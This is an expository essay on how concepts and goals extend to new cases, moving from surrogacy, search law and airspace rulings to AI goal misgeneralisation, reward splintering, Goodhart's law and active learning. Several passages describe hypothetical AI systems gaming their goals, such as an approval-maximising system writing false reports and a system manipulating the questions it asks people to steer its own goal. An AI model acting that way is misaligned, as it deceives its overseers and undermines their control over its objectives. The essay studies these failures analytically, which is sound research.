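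A court in Ohio considered the California test in 1994 and chose genetics instead. In England, the woman who carries a child is by statute its mother, whoever supplied the egg, and a couple who use a surrogate need a court order to become the parents. Under all these rules, a woman who conceives, carries and keeps her own child is its mother. The rules differ only when an embryo has moved from one body to another, and each is workable, which suggests that the old concept left the choice open.

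The new disputes over fatherhood arose from a test rather than a new way of making children. People had always known that a husband might not be the genetic father of his wife's children, so the law had long presumed that he was their father. Blood tests could now help identify the cases in which he was not the genetic father. In *Michael H. v. Gerald D.* (1989), they showed a probability of just over 98% that a girl's father was her mother's former lover. California law did not allow him to prove his paternity, and the US Supreme Court upheld that law by five votes to four. The presumption had spared courts a question they had no way to answer, but it now prevented them from considering evidence that could help answer it.

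### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, in force since 1791, forbids unreasonable searches of "persons, houses, papers, and effects". At the time, an officer who wanted to know what was in a house generally had to go in. Lessig (1996), in *Reading the Constitution in Cyberspace*, describes the citizen's security as the sum of two protections. The first was the law, which kept officers from entering without good cause. The second did not need to be written down, because the crude technology of the day kept officers from learning much without entering.

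Telephones and wiretaps made it possible to invade someone's privacy without trespassing. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), federal agents had tapped telephone lines without entering the suspects' homes or offices. Chief Justice Taft held that the Fourth Amendment limited trespass and that there had been none. Justice Brandeis dissented, arguing that the amendment had limited trespass because trespass was once the only effective way to invade someone's privacy, so it should now cover wiretaps as well. One objection was that an officer could always have listened under a window without breaking the rule. In Lessig's account, Brandeis answered that this had hardly mattered, because there had been no police forces and people could usually see an eavesdropper.

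Lessig calls Brandeis's method translation. Someone who says "danke" in Germany and "merci" in France uses different words to mean the same thing. Similarly, a judge may have to change how a text applies to preserve what it protects. Taft instead applied the old rule unchanged to the new case.

For decades the Supreme Court sided with Taft. *The Two Tests of Search Law*, a 2025 law review article, describes the strange results. In 1942, the Court ruled that agents who placed a listening device against a shared wall had not carried out a search. In 1958, police in Washington pushed a microphone on a metal rod into the wall of a house where a gambling ring met. The rod went perhaps an eighth of an inch past the middle of the wall and touched a heating duct, which carried voices from all over the house. The lower courts thought the intrusion too small to count. In *Silverman v. United States*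 (1961), the Supreme Court ruled that any unauthorised physical intrusion into the house, however slight, was a search.

In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Court held that agents had conducted a search when they fixed a microphone to the outside of a public telephone booth. Afterwards it asked whether the police had violated a "reasonable expectation of privacy", and from the 1970s until 2012 that was the only test. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about a tracking device police had attached to a car, the Court restored physical intrusion as a second test.

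| What the police do without permission | Physical intrusion (*Jones*) | Reasonable expectation of privacy (*Katz*) |
|---|---|---|
| Enter a house and read the letters in a desk | search | search |
| Push a microphone into the wall of a house | search | search |
| Fix a microphone to the outside of a telephone booth | no search | search |
| Fix a tracker to a car and follow it on public roads | search | disputed |
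| Watch a front door from the street | no search | no search |

Both tests cover the house, which is the case that worried people in 1791. *The Two Tests of Search Law* predicts that most if not all judges will accept that physical intrusion is a search and that technology that needs no intrusion requires some further doctrine. Judges disagree about how far that doctrine extends, and some justices would like to abolish *Katz* altogether.

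The tracker shows that readings of the amendment can stop agreeing for a while about a kind of case they used to agree on. If privacy is the only test, it is hard to object to recording a car's movements on public roads, where anyone may watch it. The Court had said something similar about radio beepers in 1983. So an officer could handle somebody's property without permission to gather evidence, and have a respectable argument that it was not a search. For a time, the wider reading, which was introduced to extend the amendment's protection, threatened to reduce it in a case that resembled the original ones.

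The reading that *Jones* brought back is not entirely clear either. Some lower courts take it to mean physical contact with a protected thing, while others take it to mean trespass as property lawyers define it. In 1791 the two differed little in practice. But if the police copy a suspect's emails from the company that stores them, there is no physical intrusion, and there may still be a trespass, on the theory that interfering with electronic data is like interfering with goods. *The Two Tests of Search Law* argues for physical intrusion, mainly because *Silverman* had already rejected the trespass reading. The Court in that case declined to make the Constitution depend on property law, after the lawyers had argued over who owned which part of a shared wall and one of the precedents had relied on a local custom that went back to a building regulation of George Washington's.

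### Lessig's program that searches every computer

Taft and Brandeis each thought that the amendment had a right answer about wiretaps. Lessig argues, more worryingly, that sometimes it has none. In his book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), he imagines that the FBI releases a program that copies itself onto every computer it can reach and searches for one secret government document that is illegal to possess. The program notifies the FBI if it finds the document and deletes itself if it doesn't. It does not slow the computer down, nobody notices it, and no official learns anything about the innocent.

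In the eighteenth century, a search of every house in town would have disturbed everybody, exposed their private papers to an officer and treated them all as suspects without evidence. The amendment's framers hated such searches and had no reason to ask which of these harms mattered most. If the amendment protects people from disturbance, the program is harmless. If it protects the privacy of innocent papers, the program is probably harmless too, because no person reads them. If it protects people from being searched without grounds for suspicion, the program violates the rights of everyone with a computer.

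Lessig calls this a latent ambiguity, the legal term for wording that is clear until some fact comes to light. The textbook example is an English contract of the 1860s for cotton arriving on the ship *Peerless* from Bombay. The contract was clear until the parties discovered that two ships named *Peerless* were sailing from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The buyer and the seller each had a ship in mind, but on Lessig's account the amendment's drafters had made no choice among the three evils for a judge to discover, so a judge who rules on the program is choosing for them.

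American courts have already ruled on drug-sniffing dogs, which work much like the program. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that letting a trained dog sniff luggage at an airport was not a search, in part because the dog reveals only whether there are drugs inside. In 2013 it held that bringing such a dog to the front door of a house was a search, even though the dog detected the same thing, because the officers had physically intruded on the property. The Court reconciled the two rulings by relying on physical intrusion, which was already a feature of searches in 1791. That will not help with a program that arrives over a network, and even there somebody could argue that copying code onto a private computer is itself an intrusion.

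Encryption is another of Lessig's examples. In 1791 people were free to hide things behind walls, and officers with a warrant were free to break the walls down. These freedoms never conflicted, because every wall could be broken. Officers can't break good encryption, so a judge now has to decide whether citizens may use it. Lessig searched the founders' practice for an answer and concluded that there was none. His best guess was that the government could require people to preserve a key that officers could obtain only with a warrant, but he offered this as an elaboration of what the founders did rather than a report of what they thought.

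He expected judges to defer to the legislature in such cases. He accepted that this would sometimes be prudent, provided they said openly that the old text did not settle the case, and he advised them to "kvetch".

Readers can also move from agreeing on one interpretation to agreeing on another without any period of dispute. *Translating and Transforming the Future* (Lessig, 2010) gives the example of the clause under which the president "shall hold his Office" for four years. The framers found a woman in the post unthinkable and would have taken "his" to mean a man's. Everyone now takes it to mean his or hers. The interpretation changed because what readers thought too obvious to mention had changed, not because of a machine or a newly discovered fact about the text.

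### Who owns the air above a farm

Under an old maxim of English and American law, whoever owns the soil owns everything above it, up to the heavens. For centuries this came up only in disputes about things like overhanging roofs and branches. After aeroplanes were invented, the maxim meant that a pilot could enter a thousand people's property in an afternoon.

*United States v. Causby* (1946) concerned low flights over Thomas Lee Causby's small chicken farm near an airport at Greensboro, North Carolina. Military aircraft started to use the airport during the Second World War, and bombers coming in to land passed 83 feet above his land and 67 feet above his house. About 150 of his chickens died after flying into the walls in fright, and he had to give up the business. He asked the government to pay for what it had taken from him.

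Applied as written, the maxim clearly made every flight over private land a trespass, at any height. Nobody wanted that result, because an airline would have needed permission from every owner along its route. Justice Douglas wrote for the Supreme Court that the doctrine "has no place in the modern world". He held that a landowner owns at least as much of the air as he can occupy or use together with the ground. Anyone may fly above that, but flights so low and frequent that they directly interfere with the use of the land are a taking, so the government owed Causby compensation.

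The decision worked because landowners had little use for the air a mile up. They lost the part of their right that had never been worth anything to them and kept the part they valued. Everyone still agreed about overhanging roofs and soon agreed about airliners too, so in this case a ruling made the region of agreement larger than it had been when aeroplanes arrived. There was no comparable bargain to offer Lainie Friedman Ross or Anna Johnson.

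Douglas did not say where the owner's airspace ends, because Causby's case did not require it. Few aircraft had reason to fly between the treetops and the lowest legal flight paths, so leaving the question open caused little trouble for about sixty years. Small drones now fly there, and federal rules generally keep them below 400 feet. A drone that hovers over a garden at 100 feet with a camera is far quieter than the bombers in Causby's case, and it does not kill chickens as they did. Whether it trespasses depends on whether the owner was promised peace and quiet, privacy, or the space itself.

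## Can better knowledge make the region grow again?

After Justice Douglas ruled on the air above Causby's farm, people soon agreed about more cases. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof that a finer world model never enlarges the region of agreement, because the proof assumes that each new model refines the last, the evidence about the goal stays fixed, and nobody later rules out an interpretation. In practice, any of these assumptions can fail.

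### Giving a value to a red furred cube

The agent in the earlier example might be counting red things, smooth things or cubes, and these three readings agree on only two of the eight possible patterns. Learning from its trainer that a red furred cube is worth 1 rules out counting smooth things. The other two readings agree whenever colour and shape match, so the region grows to four patterns. If she also gives a red smooth egg a 1, only counting red things is left, and the region covers all eight.

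These gains depend on the agent starting with a short list of readings. If it admits every reading that fits, the label on the furred cube adds only that cube's pattern to the region, and the label on the egg adds only one more.

A label can even reduce agreement if it shows that the list of readings was too short. Suppose the trainer gives the red furred cube a 0. The only reading left is that the goal is to count smooth things, so the region covers all eight patterns. Then she gives a red smooth egg a 0. No single-feature reading fits any more, so the agent has to consider combinations. The goal could be to count smooth cubes of any colour, or only red ones. These two readings disagree about blue smooth cubes, so the region shrinks to seven patterns.

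Labels help only if they are correct and come from cases where the readings differ. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such cases "distinguishing" levels, and assumes that designers can train an agent in them and reliably reward the true goal. It acknowledges that written reward functions may be wrong in exactly these cases. In the ward, an automatic score for visible distress would give a 1 to a sedated patient who is in pain. The agent would then use this new evidence to rule out the reading "is free of pain".

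*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that looks for gaps in what a person has shown it. The robot measures how much each feature varies across the person's demonstrations of a task and compares this with simulations in which some policies pursue the feature and others ignore it. If the demonstrations give only weak evidence about a feature, the robot tells the person and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind. It does this to distinguish real indifference from something the person left unspecified. The same doubt arose about the nurse who said that calm was good, and in both cases the person can resolve it.

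A decision can rule out interpretations, just as evidence can. If a hospital's board decides that "comfort" means freedom from pain, the agent can drop its other interpretations, even if the board has learned nothing about what anyone originally meant.

### Reconvergence

Sometimes an agent finds one concept that explains several rewards. Armstrong's police officer and social worker system never had to weigh law enforcement against happiness in training, so it had no settled value for an arrest that makes someone miserable. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong suggests that the system might later develop a feature for human approval. Its programmers approve when people say they are happy and when the law is enforced, so the system could treat both rewards as special cases of approval. It could then infer a more general reward that also covers the arrest. He calls this "reconvergence".

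Suppose the arrest scores 1 for law enforcement and 0 for happiness. It is then worth *w* on a reading that weights law enforcement by *w* and happiness by 1 − *w* in such conflicts, and the training data don't determine *w*. On the approval reading, the arrest is worth 1 if the programmers approve of it and 0 if they don't.

Adding the approval interpretation to the list cannot enlarge the region of agreement, because all the weighted interpretations still fit the training data. The region grows only if the system then discards the weighted ones, presumably because a single feature explains the rewards more simply than two features and a weight. Growth therefore violates the condition that nobody later rules out an interpretation.

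Preferring the simpler explanation is reasonable but could be wrong. The programmers may have wanted happiness and law enforcement for their own sake, and approved of them for that reason. They might also approve of something that achieves neither, such as a wrongful arrest, after reading a false police report about it. A system that maximised approval would then have a reason to write false reports.

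In the 2022 conversation on Filan's podcast, AXRP, Armstrong describes something similar in human history. People have strong feelings about fairness, but these vary with the situation and with how somebody tells the story. The principle of legal equality unified many of these feelings and left others out. Armstrong thinks that if people abandoned the principle and built a new one from the same feelings, the new one might not be very close to it. So a unifying concept can settle many disputed cases even when other concepts could also have settled them.

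Roboticists have a practical version of the same aim. *GIFT* (2026) describes a method meant to base a robot's learned reward on the person's high-level intent, so that the reward carries over to new objects and layouts without retraining.

### When the Sun stopped being a planet

Some new theories redraw old categories instead of subdividing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives the example of "planet", which included the Sun but not the Earth in Ptolemy's astronomy. Copernicus reversed this. Neither system refines the other, because each separates bodies that the other groups together. Kuhn's later account of incommensurability focused on this kind of cross-classification.

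Suppose a patron tells an agent that a chart of Mars is worth 1 and a chart of a star is worth 0. The agent assumes that bodies of the same kind have the same value, and it classifies them using the astronomy of the day.

| Body | Kind in Ptolemy | Kind in Copernicus | Agreed value before | Agreed value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | planet | planet | 1 | 1 |
| A star | star | star | 0 | 0 |
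| Sun | planet | the central body | 1 | none |
| Moon | planet | satellite | 1 | none |
| Earth | the central body | planet | none | 1 |

The change of theory brings the Earth into the region of agreement and removes the Sun and the Moon. But we can't infer from this whether the patron wants a chart of the Earth. If he wants help identifying lights in the night sky, a chart of the Moon would be more useful to him.

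The Earth gained an agreed value only because the agent stopped treating it as different in kind from Mars. Any agent can enlarge its region by dropping distinctions. If the agent with the cubes lost the ability to see texture and shape, its region would grow from two patterns back to eight, though it would have learned nothing. Merging categories can also make a goal impossible to express. If the patron had already refused to pay for a chart of the Earth, no single value for Copernican planets would fit both that refusal and his payment for Mars.

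### Disputed cases that never occur

A theory can also unite two concepts by giving us reason to believe that they never differ. In Newton's physics, a body has an inertial mass, which determines how hard it is to accelerate, and a gravitational mass, which determines how strongly gravity pulls it:

force = inertial mass × acceleration

force = gravitational mass × strength of the gravitational field

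If gravity is the only force, a body's acceleration is the field strength multiplied by the ratio of its gravitational to its inertial mass. Experiments show that all bodies fall with the same acceleration in the same field, so this ratio is the same for all of them, and with suitable units it is 1. Einstein remarks in *Relativity* that physicists had recorded this law without interpreting it. He interpreted it to mean that inertia and weight are the same quality of a body, showing itself in different circumstances.

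Suppose a customer orders the bar with the most mass. The two readings of "mass" would disagree about a metal that was unusually heavy but easy to push. If Einstein is right, no such metal is possible, which rules out the situations where the readings disagree. Strictly speaking, they agree about no more situations than before, because they would still give such a metal different values if it existed.

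*MICROSCOPE mission* (Touboul, Métris and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of whether the two masses differ. Between 2016 and 2018, a satellite carried two nested hollow cylinders around the Earth, one made of a platinum alloy and the other of a titanium alloy. The researchers measured the electrical forces needed to stop the cylinders drifting apart as they fell. If the ratio of the two kinds of mass had depended on the metal, the forces would have differed. The researchers found no difference, with an uncertainty of a few parts in 10¹⁵, equivalent to a few picograms in a one-kilogram bar.

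The customer can safely ignore a difference that small, but a physicist can't rule it out, because general relativity is incomplete and, as Touboul and colleagues explain, undiscovered forces could produce very small violations of the law. We should therefore be no more confident that a disputed case cannot occur than we are in the theory that rules it out.

Some cases that people would dispute happen not to exist. Armstrong told Filan on AXRP that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is clear. Some of the biggest fights are over embryos and fetuses, where the line is less clear. If many Neanderthals were still alive, people would also have to decide which rights they had, and Neanderthals might not value everything that we do. But technology can create new cases, as it did when surgeons learned to restart a dead donor's circulation.

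### Learning the same things in a different order

An agent may appear to keep a clear goal only because it learned things in a convenient order. In another of Armstrong's examples, every red object in training is a cube and every blue one is an egg, but colour and shape vary independently in the wider world. The agent starts in training, where it sees only colour and gets a reward for each red object. It later moves to the wider world, where it sees both colour and shape.

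Suppose the agent enters the wider world before it learns to see shape. It sees only colour, so the only natural reading of its goal is to count red objects. It gives red eggs a value of 1 without knowing that they are eggs. When it later learns to see shape, it checks possible readings against its current model. Counting cubes does not fit, because that model already gives red eggs a value of 1. The agent keeps counting red objects and never notices an ambiguity.

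If the agent learns to see shape before leaving training, it finds that counting red objects and counting cubes both fit its goal. The two readings give the same answer for every training object, so the agent doesn't have to choose between them yet. When it meets a red egg in the wider world, they give different answers. They also give different answers if the agent jumps directly from its original model to the final one. So a goal can extend naturally through two small changes in turn, even though it has no single natural extension across both at once.

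The agent that went out into the world guessed what a red egg was worth, which nobody had ever told it, and later treated that guess as evidence. This is why Armstrong would have an agent compare each new model directly with a model of its training environment. The agent must not add its own guesses to the proof's set of familiar cases. If it does, its evidence about the goal seems to grow although it has learned nothing about what the trainer wanted.

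The order of training can also affect which goals a neural network learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained many of them in a second stage with a different object. They then had each agent choose between pairs of objects, including some with colours and shapes it had never seen. If the two training objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agent's preference for that feature grew, and it developed a much weaker preference for the new object's other feature. Reversing the two stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences significantly.

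The order of training explained only a little of the variation. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicted an agent's preferences from its training history. When near-ties were excluded, the model picked the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, and a version that ignored the order of training did so in 87.1%. The agents received colour images throughout, so the experiment tests the effect of the order of lessons but not of the order in which an agent learns to make distinctions.

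### Three measures of agreement

The claim that agreement has grown or shrunk can refer to three different quantities. One is the set of situations on which all readings agree. Another is the share that this set makes up of all possible situations. The last is the number of agreed states that the agent can name, meaning the cells of its model that lie in the region. The cubes and eggs show how these can move separately. Here every reading that fits is admissible, and each entry gives the quantity before and after the change:

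| What changes | Agreed patterns | Share of possible patterns | Agreed states the agent can name |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that sees only colour starts to see texture | 8 → 4 | 100% → 50% | 2 → 2 |
| An agent that sees only colour learns to see two shades of each colour, all familiar | 8 → 8 | 100% → 100% | 2 → 4 |
| An agent that sees all three features learns that nothing red can be furred | 2 → 2 | 25% → 33% | 2 → 2 |
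| An agent that sees all three features learns the value of a red furred cube | 2 → 3 | 25% → 38% | 2 → 3 |

The number of nameable states is the easiest measure to misread. Suppose an agent counts scarlet, crimson and pink cubes all as red, but the familiar red cubes were only scarlet or crimson. If the agent learns to tell the three shades apart, it can name two agreed kinds of red cube instead of one, but the interpretations no longer agree about pink cubes. An engineer who counted agreed states would report an improvement, even though the region now covers fewer situations.

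The share also depends on how we weight situations. The table counts all patterns equally, which makes sense if an agent might produce any of them. If only one object in a thousand has an unfamiliar pattern, the readings agree on 99.9% of the objects the agent encounters by chance. That is reassuring if the agent only sorts objects that arrive on a conveyor belt, but not if it can manufacture objects with unfamiliar patterns.

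### Learning about the world and learning about the goal

Learning about metals can show, without new information about the goal, that a disputed case will never arise. But if a case is possible and the readings disagree about it, facts about the objects alone won't settle its value. The agent needs a label, a decision or some reason to prefer one reading. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result about training, that an agent may end up pursuing the wrong goal if its training environment is ambiguous between goals.

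Reconvergence needs knowledge of both the world and the goal. The system can learn by observation that its programmers approve of happiness and of law enforcement, but it must also assume that the reward was for their approval all along. Redrawing categories likewise requires assuming that the person's values follow the new theory's categories.

What people want is a fact about the world, so an agent can investigate it. When Filan asked on AXRP how to extend a man's wish for a high bank balance, Armstrong said the question was mostly empirical, and that one could answer it by finding out why the man wants the money. An agent that understood people well might therefore rule out many interpretations of its goal without another label, given some assumption about how behaviour reflects values.

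Asking people directly works only while their answers are independent of the agent's choices. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong imagines a system that can ask one of two questions and predict the answer to each. In the ward, one question might lead nurses to say that comfort means showing no distress, and the other that it means being free of pain. By choosing the question, the system would come close to choosing its own goal and having people approve it. Armstrong would train the system on examples of honest and manipulative questions so that it prefers honest ones.

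Armstrong expects this to fail eventually if the system keeps gaining knowledge and power. It could then get any answer by asking only questions that counted as honest, and it could influence people's judgements about which questions were honest. He thinks people would have nothing left to teach it at that point, since it would know that it could have got the opposite lesson. The system would have to work out the rest of its goal by its own judgement, and he suggests adding an extra layer of conservatism at the end.

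## How fast does the region shrink?

If an agent keeps learning new distinctions but gets no new evidence about its goal, the region where interpretations of that goal agree can shrink but not grow. How quickly it shrinks depends on which situations count most, which interpretations the agent admits, and how hard it searches for the best option. Toy models show how large these effects can be. Figures without a source are original calculations and hold only under the assumptions given with them.

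### Strange patterns and strange objects

With the red cubes and blue eggs, each new feature halved the share of patterns on which all readings agreed, even when each reading used only one feature. For *j* two-valued features, that share is 2/2*ʲ*, because all readings agree only on the two familiar patterns.

The share falls much more slowly if we weight patterns by how often they occur. Suppose each object belongs to one of two underlying kinds, and each of its features independently matches its kind 99% of the time. The readings then agree about an object when all its features match, which happens with probability 0.99*ʲ*.

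| Features noticed | Agreed share of patterns | Agreed share of everyday objects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 98% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 96% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 90% |
| 100 | almost zero | 37% |

Both columns fall exponentially, but the second takes 69 new features to halve, where the first takes one.

The second column also depends on features failing to match their kind independently of one another. Suppose instead that a coin toss settles each feature of one object in fifty, while every feature of the other objects matches its kind. Each feature still matches 99% of the time, but the mismatches are now concentrated in a few objects, so the readings agree about at least 98% of objects however many features the agent learns to notice.

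The choice of readings can matter just as much. Everybody still counts a dog that has lost a leg as a dog, so people evidently don't require every usual feature. Suppose the agent notices ten features and admits only readings that give an object a 1 if it has at least *m* of the ten features of a red cube, where *m* can be anything from 3 to 8. These readings agree about any object with at least eight of the features or at most two. That covers 112 of the 1,024 patterns, or 11%, compared with two patterns before, and 99.99% of everyday objects.

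With a hundred features and thresholds from 21 to 80, these tolerant readings agree on practically all everyday objects but on only one in a billion possible patterns. An agent could sort everyday objects for years without meeting one the readings disagree on, even though they would disagree on nearly everything it could build from scratch.

### The best option on two readings

An agent that optimises looks for whatever scores highest instead of sampling from either of these distributions. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described the trouble this causes in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018). Scandinavian countries come out happiest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is.

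Alexander imagines a child who learns the word "happy" from clear examples, such as a millionaire with a loving family (happy) and a prisoner in chronic pain (not happy). The examples don't determine which feature the word stands for. Two people who learned it this way will agree that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, but may disagree about whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica. They might give the same answer to 99.9% of such questions and never find out that their concepts differ.

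Alexander took the statistical idea from *Why the tails come apart*, a 2014 forum post. A scatter plot of two correlated scores usually looks like a tilted ellipse. Its tip is rounded, so the point furthest to the right is not the highest point. The post also gives a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent of each other. Few people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, and those few will probably be about average in conscientiousness. Dozens of times as many people are three standard deviations above average in intelligence, and some of them will also be two above average in conscientiousness, which makes them richer because their total is five rather than four.

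To see how fast the tails come apart, suppose an agent has *n* options and two readings of its goal, whose scores are normally distributed with correlation *r*. Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev (2015), in *Probabilities of concurrent extremes*, give an exact formula for the chance that one option is the best on both:

*pₙ* = *n* · E[*F*(*X*, *Y*)*ⁿ*⁻¹]

Here *X* and *Y* are an option's two scores, and *F*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that an option scores at most *x* on the first reading and at most *y* on the second. In the formula, any of the *n* options can win, and it wins if the other *n* − 1 all score lower on both readings.

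For normal scores, a shortcut gives the approximate rate. An option that wins on both readings has to be roughly a one-in-*n* option on each. Mhalla, Opitz and Chavez-Demoulin (2018), in *Exceedance-based nonlinear regression of tail dependence*, quote a result by Ledford and Tawn on how often this happens. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the probability for a single option falls as *n* to the power −2/(1 + *r*). There are *n* options, so we multiply by *n*, and the chance of a double winner falls roughly as

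*n* to the power −(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)

At a million options, this power alone is about 0.5 for *r* = 0.9 and 0.01 for *r* = 0.5. The logarithmic factor makes a real difference, however, and including it more than halves both numbers. These are the results of a fuller calculation:

| Correlation between readings | 2 options | 1,000 options | 1,000,000 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
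| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If an agent searches a million options, two readings with a correlation of 0.9 will rank different options first about four times in five, even though they would look nearly interchangeable in everyday use. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* uses simulations to find the correlation that gives an even chance of both readings ranking the same option first. That correlation is 0.78 for ten options and 0.92 for 193. The same page says that as the number of options *n* grows, the chance eventually approaches 1/*n*, as if the readings were unrelated, but this is too low for positively correlated readings. At a correlation of 0.5 and a million options, the chance is still thousands of times higher than 1/*n*.

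An agent may also search by trying options one at a time and keeping the best so far. *Multivariate records based on dominance* (Hwang and Tsai, 2010) cites a proof by Gnedin about how often a new option beats all earlier ones on every score at once. For normal scores that aren't perfectly correlated, the chance that the *n*th option does so falls as *n* to a power steeper than −1, again with a logarithmic factor. These probabilities have a finite sum, so even an endless search will find only a finite number of options that set records on both readings at once, though it will keep finding records on one reading or the other.

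The chance that two readings agree on the best option doesn't always fall to zero as the number of options grows. Dombry and colleagues studied whether two weather stations have their wettest day on the same date, which can happen if one great storm drenches both. In some models of such extremes, the chance of a shared maximum levels off above zero as the number of days grows. Suppose two readings put 75% of random pairs of options in the same order. If their scores are normally distributed, they have about a 3% chance of sharing a top choice among a million options. In one of the storm-like models, that chance stays at about 50% however many options there are. Agreement about ordinary pairs is therefore weak evidence about agreement at the extremes, unless we also know what produces the extremes.

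### The cost of choosing by the wrong reading

If the best option on each reading also scores well on the other, it may not matter much that the two best options differ. With normal scores, the best of a million options is on average about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. If the agent picks it using one reading, its expected score on the other is *r* times as high. For *r* = 0.9 this is 4.4 standard deviations, which beats all but about six options in a million. For *r* = 0.5 it is 2.4, which beats 99% of them. In this model, an agent that chooses by the wrong reading therefore gets a good option, though not the best available, and a longer search raises its expected score on both readings.

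Alexander doubted that moral disagreements were this mild. The person with the strongest arms usually has a good grip too, but the outcome a utilitarian might rate as best, a universe converted into nervous tissue experiencing euphoria, would be an abomination on a religious view. He compared moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland. Passengers can take any of these lines along that stretch, but beyond it one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map.

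The mathematics of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, covers both cases. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the measure as the true goal plus an error and study what happens to the true goal as the agent insists on ever higher values of the measure. For an agent with two readings of its goal, the measure is the reading it maximises and the true goal is the one its designer meant.

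If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more than the error, the true goal keeps rising as the agent selects harder on the measure. The correlation between the measure and the goal fades to zero among the selected options, but the agent still does what the designer wanted. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign.

The result is much worse in their other example. True scores follow an exponential distribution and errors have a heavy tail, so enormous errors are far more common than enormous true scores. The largest errors also tend to occur where true scores are lowest. If the agent accepts only options whose measure exceeds a high threshold *m*, their average true score falls in proportion to 1/*m*^(*b* − 1), where *b* describes the tail of the error. With *b* = 3, doubling the threshold cuts the average true score to a quarter.

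*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises several such results by comparing the tails of the true goal and the error. Optimising remains useful when the true goal has the heavier tail, and becomes useless or harmful as the error's tail gets heavier. But in Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example, the true score falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because of how the error is related to the goal. So a designer needs to know that relationship as well as the shapes of the two tails. In the ward, heavy sedation without a painkiller does well on "shows no distress" because it hides pain, and an agent that searches hard for ways to keep patients calm will find it.

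### Labels against distinctions

If the agent allows every reading that fits the labels, each label can restore agreement in only one cell. A new distinction that splits every cell in two therefore doubles the number of labels needed before all readings agree everywhere. Ten such distinctions require 1,024 labels, and twenty require more than a million.

The agent needs far fewer labels if the list of readings is short. Suppose it knows that its goal depends on exactly one of 16 features. The trainer can show it an object with eight features of a red cube and eight of a blue egg. Whichever label she gives, it contradicts eight readings, which the agent can discard. A second object can split the remaining eight in half, and after four labels only one reading is left. With 32 features she would need five labels, so doubling the number of features adds only one label.

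The right objects are hard to find. If each feature matches its kind 99% of the time, an object with eight of its 16 features out of place turns up about once in a trillion, so the trainer would have to make one. If she labels whatever arrives, she will need about a hundred labels on average, because most objects have all their usual features and their labels rule out no readings. If the agent instead asked for a label only when its remaining readings disagreed about an object, it would need about eight labels, but it would still have to see about a hundred objects.

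### The disagreement coefficient

The last of these strategies belongs to active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples a person should label. Researchers in this field call the situations outside the agreement region the region of disagreement. In 2007 Steve Hanneke introduced a number, the disagreement coefficient, that describes how quickly this region collapses as the learner closes in on the right answer. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025), which applies the idea to learning rewards, defines it as

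θ = the largest value, over all ρ > 0, of *P*(DIS(*B*(*h*\*, ρ))) / ρ

Here *h*\* is the correct reading, and *B*(*h*\*, ρ) contains all the admissible readings that differ from it on at most a share ρ of situations. DIS gives the situations on which at least two of those readings disagree, and *P* measures how often these occur. The coefficient is high if many readings are each wrong about only a few situations, but about different ones, so that together they disagree on a large share of situations.

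In the example with 16 features, each wrong reading differs from the correct one on about 2% of everyday objects. At least one reading disagrees with the others on about 15% of objects, so the coefficient is about 7.5. If all patterns were equally common, any two readings would differ on half of them, and all the readings would agree on only 0.003%. The coefficient would then be only about 2. A few labels would restore the agreement region, because nearly every object the trainer could label would rule out about half of the readings.

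*The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) describes the worst case, with *n* equally common situations and *n* rivals to the correct reading, each wrong about a different situation. Each rival is wrong only 1/*n* of the time, but every situation has a rival that gets it wrong, so the disagreement coefficient is *n* and the learner needs a label for every situation. An agent that allows every reading that fits faces this worst case for all its unfamiliar patterns.

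The coefficient bounds the number of labels a learner needs if it queries only situations in the region of disagreement, as *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) explains. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) shows that this number grows only logarithmically with the precision required if some reading on the list is exactly right, the labels contain no mistakes, and the coefficient is bounded. Halving the remaining errors then takes a roughly fixed number of extra labels. Under the standard guarantee for a learner that labels random examples, each halving roughly doubles the total number of labels needed.

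This upper limit applies to one family of methods, and a learner that chooses its questions more carefully can do better. *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* (2021) constructs cases in which any method that picks questions at random from the region of disagreement does badly. The example with 16 features shows a milder version of this problem, since the agent that asks about whatever disputed object comes along needs eight labels and the trainer who designs her own objects needs four.

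The coefficient also applies only to a fixed list of readings and a fixed world model. It measures how efficiently labels can remove disagreement, but not how much disagreement the next refinement will add. After a refinement that adds new readings, the designer has to recalculate it.

### Agreed options and reachable options

For a cautious agent that acts only where its interpretations agree, the share of reachable situations inside the agreement region matters more in practice than the region's size. If *R* is the set of situations the agent can reach and *A* is the agreement region, this share is the size of *A* ∩ *R* divided by the size of *R*. It can fall even if the agent learns no new distinctions, because *R* grows when the agent becomes more powerful.

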